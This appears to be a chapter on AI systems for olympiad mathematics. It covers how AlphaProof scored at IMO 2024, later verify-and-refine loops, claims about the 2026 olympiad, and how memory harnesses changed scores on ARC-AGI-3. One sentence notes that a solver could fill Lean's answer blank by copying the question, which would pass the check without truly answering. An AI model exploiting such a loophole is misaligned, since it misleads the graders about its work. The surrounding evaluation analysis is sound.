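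## AlphaProof at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof, the prover that AlphaProof Nexus can use for individual steps, first became known for a contest result. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored as many points as a silver medallist at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO sets six problems for school students, each worth seven points. As with Ben Green's problem, people first had to turn the questions into formal statements.

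The announcement gave few technical details. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the method and what people and each model did during the contest.

### Proofs as moves in a game

To write a proof in Lean, the user first states a theorem. Lean displays the available facts and the goals still to prove. The user then enters a tactic, a command that carries out one step, and Lean displays what remains. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q", a second splits the goal into "Q" and "P", and the assumption proves both. Once no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the complete proof. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions, theorems and tactics.

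AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game in which the moves are tactics. Its proof network, a language model with 3 billion weights, takes Lean's display as input and outputs a set of tactics worth trying, along with a value that estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. If a goal splits into parts that need three and seven more tactics, the value counts only the longer part, which rewards splitting a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

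The harness uses these outputs to guide a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. At each new state $s$, the network proposes six tactics and Lean discards the invalid ones. The search then follows the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

$Q$ is higher when the proof looks shorter. It equals $0.99^{k-1}$ if the search estimates that $k$ steps are left, so a tactic on a 10-step path scores 0.91 and one on a 50-step path scores 0.61. The second term is larger for tactics that have a high probability $\pi$ from the network and a low number of previous tries $N$. The settings $c$ and $\tau$ control the strength of this preference. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

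Hubert and colleagues compared the network at different stages of training. The fully trained network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search, so search could not replace what the trained weights contributed.

### Training before the contest

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 examples of steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs. The next stage of training required problems in Lean, but few existed, so the team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language. Gemini translated each problem in many ways, producing around 80 million formal statements.

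Mistranslations did little harm at this stage because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean could check the result. The network learned from its successful proofs and disproofs, and the team discarded failed attempts.

This main stage of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) running for 20 days. Producing the translations took roughly another 100,000 TPU-days.

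### Further training on a single problem

When ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. If the problem concerns all real numbers, for example, a variant might cover only whole numbers. Gemini's prompts include examples drawn from 791 pairs of problems and variants. Gemini then builds on promising variants to write more, over as many as 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for one target problem.

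A copy of the network then trains on the target and its variants in the same way as before, and the methods it learns from the easier variants may eventually work on the target.

Hubert and colleagues measured how extra computing affected results on formal-imo, a set of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems that experts had translated into Lean.

| Method | Average compute per problem | All problems | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
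|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The network solved a third of the problems with two minutes on one chip, so a large part of its ability was general. The remaining gains took far more computing, and the result in the last row required 360,000 times as much as the result in the first.

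It is harder to tell how much the special training itself added. Increasing ordinary search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, raised the solve rate by 10.5 points. Special training with 50 TPU-days used 100 times as much computing and added another 10.2 points. Both gains amount to four or five points per tenfold increase in computing. Hubert and colleagues report no result for ordinary search with 50 TPU-days, so some of the second gain may have come from the extra computing alone. Their results on the Putnam competition for undergraduates are better evidence for the special training. Increasing it tenfold there, from 50 to 500 TPU-days, added 10.6 points, almost as much as the 360-fold increase in search had.

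### One problem in two languages

The team stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the 2024 problems came out, so AlphaProof couldn't have seen the problems or their solutions in training. As soon as the problems were released, experts translated the five non-geometry ones into Lean by hand.

Problem 1 (P1) asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive integer $n$, the sum

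$$\lfloor\alpha\rfloor+\lfloor2\alpha\rfloor+\dots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Slightly tidied, the core of the Lean version is:

```
{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _
```

Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, confirmed that AlphaProof received P1 with a blank in place of the answer. The blank stood for the set of real numbers α such that every positive integer n divides the sum of ⌊iα⌋ for i from 1 to n. The correct answer is the set of even integers.

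The translation states the question exactly by specifying what kind of number each symbol stands for and linking "multiple" and "rounding down" to definitions in Mathlib, which come with theorems AlphaProof can use. It gives no hint about the answer or the method. It helps only modestly on P1, because the English version is already close to a formula.

A translator can still make mistakes. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers. A careless translation can therefore be false or much too easy when the original problem is neither. Joseph Myers, one of the two judges of AlphaProof's solutions, warns about this in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to translating such problems. He considers mistakes likely when nobody has tested a statement by also formalizing a solution. He also notes that a solver could fill the answer blank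 by copying the left-hand side. Lean would accept this, so a person has to judge whether the solver has really answered the question.

P5 was much harder to translate. In the English version in Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), a snail called Turbo tries to cross a grid containing hidden monsters, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. A student can reason about Turbo's strategy without defining "attempt", but a Lean statement has to specify what an attempt is, what Turbo learns from it and how that determines the next one. The experts' first efforts failed, and they had no working version by the end of the first day.

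Myers criticizes the AlphaProof team for putting definitions inside the theorem as assumptions. A Lean user would normally write them separately, including P6's definition of an "aquaesulian" function. The team's choice meant that the system never had to handle a file with several definitions. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* (2025) follows the same practice because it is closest to miniF2F, an earlier benchmark. People therefore wrote the problems in a narrower format than a working mathematician might use, although this doesn't make the mathematics easier.

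### From 500 guesses to 28 points

Four of the five translated problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, propose 500 candidate answers. The model could run Python code, and its prompt included hand-written examples. Its candidates included the correct answer for all four problems.

AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. A candidate such as "all integers" for P1 fails at $\alpha=1$ and $n=2$, because $1+2=3$ is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to P1 and 98% of those to P2.

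For P6, AlphaProof eliminated only 7% of the candidate answers. The problem is to show that $f(r)+f(-r)$ can take at most $c$ different values for any aquaesulian function $f$, and to find the smallest such $c$, which is 2. A guess of 1 can be refuted by finding one function for which the sum takes two values. To refute a guess of 5, however, AlphaProof would have to prove that the sum never takes more than four values, which is a large part of the original problem and probably explains the low rate. The main text of the *Nature* paper describes AlphaProof as rapidly refuting the vast majority of wrong candidates, but this is true only of P1 and P2.

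The guesses also deserve different amounts of credit. Gemini had to propose the even integers as the answer to P1, whereas a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 500 would have contained the right answer to P6.

With the candidates in place, AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning to prove P1, P2 and P6, taking two to three days on each. The network that found these proofs therefore had different weights from the one the team had frozen before the contest. AlphaProof did not solve P3 or P5, the two combinatorics problems.

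The remaining problem, P4, was about geometry. Mathlib lacked several concepts needed to state such problems, including incircles, so the team gave P4 to AlphaGeometry 2. That system combines a Gemini-based language model with a symbolic deduction engine. It solved P4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version.

Lean's kernel verified AlphaProof's three proofs. Myers and the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers then graded them under the IMO's rules and gave them full marks. With P4, the total was 28 points out of 42, one below the threshold for gold. Only five of the 609 contestants solved P6.

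The proofs are evidence that AlphaProof was not following human solutions. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in the forum discussion, noticed that the proof of P2 begins with an induction on the number 12, but the induction is unnecessary because the first case contains the whole substance of the argument. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took such oddities as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from human writing.

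### What people supplied

Most of the human work went into parts that AlphaProof could use on any problem.

| Human input | Purpose | Needed again for each problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, including 300,000 proof steps | Teaching the network to write tactics and giving it theorems to use | No |
| About 1 million problems in ordinary language | Source of the training problems | No |
| About 2,500 hand-translated problems | Teaching Gemini to translate | No |
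| About 100 extra theorems, with some definitions and tactics | Filling gaps in Mathlib | No |
| 791 pairs of problems and variants | Showing Gemini how to write variants | No |
| Hand-written examples for the answer prompt | Showing Gemini how to propose answers | No |
| Lean statements of the contest problems | Giving AlphaProof something to prove | Yes |
| Choice between AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Sending geometry to the right system | Yes, though the rule was simple |

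The extra theorems do not appear to have been hints. Hubert and colleagues describe them as elementary and general-purpose. One added tactic, for example, simplifies "the numerator of 3/4" to 3. The Lean community has since accepted many of the additions into Mathlib. The additions were in place before anyone on the team saw the contest problems.

AlphaProof's harness is more reusable than AlphaEvolve's because Lean can check a proof of any theorem that someone can state in it, while AlphaEvolve needs a new evaluator for most problems. This reuse is more limited in research. Mathlib covers competition mathematics well, but Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that research often requires new concepts.

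Several models also share the credit. The proof network found the proofs, Gemini supplied the candidate answers and many of the variants, and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a quarter of the points.

### The score under the contest clock

Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours, with three problems in each. The combined system solved only P4 within that limit. P1, P2 and P6 each took at least two days, so under contest time limits it would have scored 7 points out of 42. This score is an inference from the published times. Neither Google DeepMind nor the judges reported it, and it doesn't account for the time people spent translating the problems.

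The 7 points are specific to this run and don't show the limits of the method, because the IMO restricts hours but has no rule about computer chips. If the work could be divided perfectly, 500 TPU-days would fit into 4.5 hours on about 2,700 chips, fewer than the 4,000 in the team's example for the main training. But each round of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, so the work can't be divided perfectly. Hubert and colleagues don't report how many chips they used during the contest.

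Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked in the forum discussion whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. Gowers agreed in a post quoted by Scientific American that students given that much time would undoubtedly have scored higher. He added that the result was still well beyond what automatic provers could do before, and that the times would probably fall. The comparison with silver medallists therefore holds only for points. The three days matter less for research, where a problem can take months.

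### How much the hand translation mattered

The team consulted the judges, who did not consider the translation important and said their main concern was whether the system could solve the problems once someone had stated them formally. Hubert and colleagues also compare the Lean versions to the translations students receive in their own languages.

The paper's best evidence comes from a side experiment that ran the automatic translator on the contest problems. It correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. If AlphaProof had worked from those versions, it could plausibly have earned the same points.

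The translator's general record is less reassuring. Before the contest, the team had tested it on 50 past IMO problems, with one final translation of each, and a panel of Lean experts judged 60% of them correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. P1 and P6 are algebra and P2 is number theory. If they were typical of their subjects and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all three right was

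$$0.813\times0.813\times0.769\approx0.51$$

The side experiment therefore succeeded partly by luck. The 60% also came after several automatic checks, including a vote among different translations and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the result. When those checks missed a mistake, only a person comparing the Lean version with the English original could have caught it, and a system working alone might have spent three days proving the wrong theorem.

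The comparison with students' translations is also weaker than it looks, because a Lean version of P5 has to define what a strategy is, whereas a French version leaves that for the student to work out. Experts spent more than a day on that definition, and AlphaProof could not start until they finished.

Hand translation probably made little difference to the 28 points, because AlphaProof failed to solve the problems that were hard to translate. It matters more to the broader claim that an AI could sit the exam, which would require a system to read all six problems reliably. AlphaProof could not do this, though other systems were working directly from the English problem statements a year later.

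### The announcement and its retellings

Google DeepMind's announcement disclosed the two facts that critics most often raise: people had manually translated the problems, and some solutions took up to three days. It also mentioned the students' 4.5-hour sessions for comparison. The company later added a note about the *Nature* paper, but an October 2024 copy of the page already contains both disclosures.

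The announcement was less clear about who found the answers. It credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer" to three problems and did not mention the 500 candidate answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The only sign of a separate step was an acknowledgement of the people who had worked on "final answer determination". When the proofs came out, another forum member asked whether people had supplied the answers. Buzzard replied that they had not, and that if they had, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". The announcement also left out the size of the training run and the difficulty of translating P5.

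Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), published the same day, obscured the human role further by reporting that AlphaProof teaches itself "without human intervention". The phrase fairly describes the reinforcement learning loop, which runs without a person marking each proof, but people had written the library and chosen the problems that the loop depended on, and they translated the contest questions.

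A later blog post by Apolo said the system used a specially trained Gemini to translate problems, then reinforcement learning to find the proofs. AlphaProof trained this way, but in the contest experts translated the problems. A reader of the post would therefore credit the AI with the one step that people had to repeat for every problem. The *Nature* paper's abstract could leave a similar impression, since it mentions "auto-formalized problems" and "multi-day computation" but not the hand translation, which appears only in the body.

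## Olympiad systems since 2025: harness parts taken over by the model

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced 35 points out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, the threshold for gold. Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. AlphaProof had depended on more than translation, however, so this may be a less clear case of the model taking over the harness's work than it looks.

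### What remained of the 2024 pipeline

| Part | AlphaProof, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Experts, by hand | None | None |
| Guessing the answer | 500 candidates from another model | No separate step disclosed | No separate step disclosed |
| Proof search | Tree search and extra training on each problem | "Parallel thinking" | Substantial computing, method undisclosed |
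| Checking | Lean, then two judges | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO winners |
| Time | Two to three days for each AlphaProof proof | Within 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |

The translation step disappeared. The separate guessing step probably did too, because a model that reasons in English can change its answer partway through an argument.

Google's system still searched, but in a different form. It explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). They don't say how many it explored or how it combined them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's model used substantial computing while it worked, but doesn't give a figure.

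Checking proofs became less reliable because people had to grade them without Lean's guarantee of correctness. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the model behind them. OpenAI arranged its own test, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that nobody had yet independently confirmed the result.

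The two laboratories also described different amounts of preparation. Google gave its model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, general hints about IMO problems, and "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions. It is unclear from that wording whether the model trained on the corpus or could consult it during the contest, in which case the corpus would be part of the harness. In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's Alexander Wei denied using a "narrow, task-specific methodology". His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI made the stronger claim of generality, but that claim rests on posts by its employees, and its score has less outside confirmation than Google's.

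### A review loop for public models

Public models did much worse on the same problems. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, generated 32 solutions per problem with each model, had the model pick the best, and gave that one to human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. These are about 13, 9 and 16 points out of 42, all below the bronze threshold of 19.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the same three models in a loop, and each solved five of the six problems. The loop works as follows:

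1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a verifier and lists the problems it finds, separating critical errors from gaps in justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews that list and deletes false alarms.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.

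The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times. If the verifier missed a particular mistake three times in ten, and the checks were independent, it would miss the mistake in all five about once in 400 attempts.

Part of the benefit comes from letting the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each later step let it use up to 32,768 more.

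Huang and Yang argue that the gain over MathArena's figures isolates their pipeline's contribution. That claim is too strong, because they ran the loop "some number of times" per problem without matching its compute to the baseline's 32 attempts. In a more convincing later test, MathArena itself ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone.

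The harness clearly mattered, but it helped in a different way from FunSearch's skeleton or AlphaEvolve's evaluators. People supplied a procedure for checking work, and the models supplied the mathematical ideas. The published prompts contain no mathematics specific to any problem, and the models had no web search, code or other tools. The harness was also reused for the university competition without a redesign.

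### Training models to use the loop

Researchers soon began training models on the steps of such loops. *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reasons in rounds and saves each verified intermediate result for the next. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the model inside that loop. The system scored 26 of 35 points on the non-geometry problems of IMO 2025.

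Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, did something similar with a much smaller model, of 4 billion weights. They first trained it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-weight model specialized in olympiad mathematics. They then used reinforcement learning, with a marking scheme for each problem that awarded up to seven points for specified steps. In the last stage, the model worked in short rounds, and each round after the first started from the problem and a summary of the progress so far.

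After this last stage, the loop was still necessary and had become more useful. In a single round, the model trained on summaries did about as well as one trained without them, but over several rounds it improved considerably more. Training had taught it to work with this harness, much as Polar's training apparently taught a model to work inside Codex.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Its developers trained it on 338,000 examples written by a larger model, including examples of checking and repairing proofs. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding first correct answers and then complete proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. When most attempts at a problem failed, the training process turned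 the failures into new exercises in finding and fixing the mistake.

| Model | Test | Alone | With a loop |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench | 40% | 57% |
| QED-Nano | ProofBench | 45% | 63% |
| SU-01 | IMO-ProofBench | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| SU-01 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 15 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

SU-01's loop follows Huang and Yang's. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, training raised the starting model's score from 6.2% to 38.1%, and the loop raised it to 49.5%. Training therefore contributed nearly three times as many points as the loop. But at both olympiads, the loop raised the result from bronze to gold. The size of that gain is uncertain, because human experts graded the proofs written with the loop, while an automatic grader marked those written without it.

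### Claims about the 2026 olympiad

The first perfect scores by AI systems came in July 2026, from Huawei's Celia and from dots-note-3.0, a model by the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) credited RedNote alone with the first perfect score, while The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported both. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks.

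Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students sat the exam, had to submit solutions within a time limit, and could not intervene. It also said the solutions went to the IMO's organizers for grading. The Straits Times attributes both scores to the companies and quotes no confirmation from the organizers. Even official grading would show only that the proofs were correct, not how much searching produced them.

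Investor Deedy Das said he gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. Those scores are therefore weaker evidence than a grade from the IMO.

The score for NVIDIA's entry depended on the grader. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold threshold. NVIDIA's own verifier had put the total at roughly 32, and a jury of three models from other companies gave roughly the same total when it reassessed the proofs afterwards. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each.

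The system used no Lean or other tools, but its harness was large. Three versions of one model wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the system fed the best attempts and their criticisms into up to seven more rounds. It ranked the finalists using another 48 judgments of each. The run took the equivalent of about 4,800 hours on a single high-end chip.

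Repeated checks didn't catch every mistake. In a test on 30 other problems, the system accepted a proof that a counterexample refuted. Each of the three versions had judged it eight times, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks. The calculation of one survivor in 400 therefore does not hold when every check misses the same mistake. Checking is the part of the 2024 pipeline that models have least convincingly taken over.

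### A test for absorption

To test whether a later model has absorbed a component, one can fix the task, remove the component, and compare model generations. Let $S(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, and let $H_{-k}$ be the same harness without component $k$. The component's contribution is

$$\Delta_k(M)=S(M,H)-S(M,H_{-k})$$

A newer model $M_2$ has absorbed what the component did for an older model $M_1$ if

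$$\Delta_k(M_2)<\Delta_k(M_1)\quad\text{and}\quad S(M_2,H_{-k})\ge S(M_1,H)$$

The second condition is necessary because a component can also stop helping when a model is too weak to use it. The task must be hard enough that the older system doesn't already score full marks, and new enough that the newer model hasn't trained on the solutions. The computing budget should also stay the same, or gains from a longer run may be credited to the model.

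No published comparison described here meets all these requirements, but several come close. On IMO 2025, the review loop added about 22 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 to SU-01. The first condition holds, but SU-01 alone scored 21 points, below the 35 that Gemini reached with the loop. This suggests that SU-01 has taken over at most part of the loop's function. The comparison is also limited because the models come from different developers and had different baselines.

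Moshkov and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because their two specialized models started from the same general one. They ran each model in its own loop on the 30 test problems, worth 210 points in total. These are the points from proofs that each loop had accepted by the end of a round:

| Round | General model | Trained on examples | Trained by reinforcement | All three together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
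| 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 72 | 98 | 82 | 160 |
| 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |

The model trained on examples scored 70 in its first round, about what the general model scored in its second, so training had apparently replaced one round of the loop. After eight rounds the trained model led by only two points, which suggests the gain was mostly in speed. Even these results may overstate the benefit of training, because the team chose the problems partly by how hard the general model had found them, including ten it had failed to solve.

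*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) compares models with and without a more elaborate workflow. In that workflow, one session of a model writes a solution and a separate session reviews it without seeing the first one's reasoning. The writing session can look up facts in a prepared reference library, and mathematical proofs must also pass a Lean check. The baseline is OpenAI's Codex harness with its "/Goal" feature, which already lets the model use tools and test its work. With each setup, the models attempted the six IMO 2026 problems, which Axiom Math had translated into Lean.

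| Model | Problems solved with Codex | With the full workflow |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

The workflow made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved everything without it, or to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which couldn't solve the last two problems even with it. Only GPT-5.6 Sol meets the second condition when compared with Kimi K3 using the workflow. These are competing models from about the same period, so the table shows how the need for a harness varies with ability, but not when a line of models stopped needing one.

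### Parts that moved instead of disappearing

GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depends on the task. On 100 research-level problems in Lean, it solved 34 with Codex and 63 with the workflow. The Codex runs stopped making progress after about 30 hours, while the workflow kept finding proofs over 150 hours. A model can stop needing a harness for olympiad problems and still benefit from it on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in time, token budgets and stopping rules may have affected their comparisons.

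How much a harness appears to contribute also depends on how much of it a test removes. On 50 undergraduate competition problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 in a direct call with no tools, 46 with Codex and all 50 with the workflow. Kimi K3 solved 1, 4 and 47 under the same conditions. The team calls these figures provisional, but the differences are large. GPT-5.6 Sol gets most of its score from a harness, but a comparison of only Codex and the workflow would miss this because both are harnesses.

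Products can hide the same dependence. Deep Think runs its parallel search inside what users know as a single model. If NVIDIA put its whole olympiad system behind a text box, a user would send in a problem and get one proof back, with no sign of the 384 first attempts. An outsider who removed every visible prompt and tool would still be testing the model together with the hidden search, and might wrongly conclude that the model had taken over the harness's work. Tworek's statement that OpenAI used no special framework would rule this out for its 2025 result, but outsiders can't check it.

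Other human work has moved into training. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 people by name for providing data and evaluations. SU-01's training problems came partly from human-written olympiad textbooks, forums and teaching materials. NVIDIA trained one of its specialists on about 415,000 examples, 57% of which involved judging a proof. Huang and Yang had used a prompt to ask for that skill. NVIDIA trained the model to do it, but still ran an explicit checking loop.

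Models now do some of this work. Gemini 3 Pro wrote QED-Nano's marking schemes, and a smaller OpenAI model applied them during training. But Qu and colleagues point out that developing DeepSeekMath-V2 had required human judgments at several stages. DeepSeekMath-V2 then supplied the proofs used to train QED-Nano and the rewards used to train SU-01, so some human marking reached both systems indirectly.

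Developers do this kind of training once, but it doesn't necessarily help as much beyond olympiads. SU-01 scored 11.7% on a set of research-style science questions, up from 3.3% for the model its developers started with. Some of the skill transferred, but SU-01's gold-medal score was a poor guide to how well it would do on research.

### Whether absorption vindicates an earlier claim

Suppose someone said in July 2024 that AI had reached the silver-medal standard, and a critic replied that the AI couldn't read the exam paper. A year later, when systems worked from the official text, both people could claim they had been right.

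The 2024 announcement was true, apart from the time limit, if it meant that AlphaProof and its translators had achieved the result together, but false if it meant that an AI could sit the exam. Later systems don't affect the first claim, and the 2025 results give the capability in the second a later date. They also support a forecast that someone might have made in 2024, that hand translation would soon stop being an obstacle. But the new systems removed that obstacle by abandoning Lean, so their results do not vindicate AlphaProof's method or show that its network could have managed without help.

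Huang and Yang claimed instead that existing models already had strong mathematical abilities that a good procedure could bring out. This claim needed less confirmation from later results. Their loop contained no solutions and the models' weights didn't change, so the mathematics in the proofs had to come from the models. A later model that succeeds in one call would show that the procedure is no longer necessary, but it wouldn't change what the 2025 experiment established about the earlier models.

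Credit for help that contains a mathematical idea is harder to reassign. If a new model found FunSearch's symmetry restriction by itself, that would be evidence of the new model's ability but not of Codey's, since people found the restriction for Codey. Seeing which harness parts models take over is more useful for predicting how long models will need such help, and the olympiad cases suggest very different lengths of time. Hand translation became unnecessary for the olympiad within a year, while review loops like Huang and Yang's were still adding proofs on harder problems 15 months after the 2025 olympiad.

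## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

The clearest published comparison of one model in different harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### How the scoring works

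The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are private and used for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

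To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level, $h$, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/(1+2+3+4+5+6)$, or 29%. The overall score is the average across games.

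Memory is valuable because an AI that forgets what a key does has to press it again, and the extra actions lower its score even if it finishes the level. A total of 62.7% could mean that an AI failed many of the later levels, or that it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

### What the model could remember

At launch, ARC Prize said its official scores would use no harness. The tests still used a small harness in the broad sense of the word, with a prompt telling the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model had no tools. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50%.

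The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied 160 replays with the help of coding agents and concluded that the models often identified what an action did but failed to derive a general rule from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

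In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of its own models' trouble to two features of the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the hidden reasoning the model had produced before its visible reply. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation had room for at most 42 grids, while a game can take hundreds of actions.

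Suppose the model works out on turn 10 that a door opens only after a block covers a switch, but replies with just the name of a key to press. On turn 11 it can see which key it pressed but not why. To keep the idea, the model has to write it in the visible reply, and even that disappears once enough later messages arrive.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The claim that the settings tripled the score is based on the 13.3%, not on Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from the semi-private games.

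OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, and it gave no separate result for each setting. Its explanation also fits some failures better than others. Within six steps, before the harness would have dropped any messages, Opus 4.7 missed the connection between rotating and painting. Losing its earlier reasoning might have contributed, but the model may simply have failed to see it.

### Astra at six levels of reasoning

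In September, ARC Prize moved the comparison to the semi-private games. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model includes in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features compact long conversations and preserve the hidden reasoning in a form ARC Prize can't read.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

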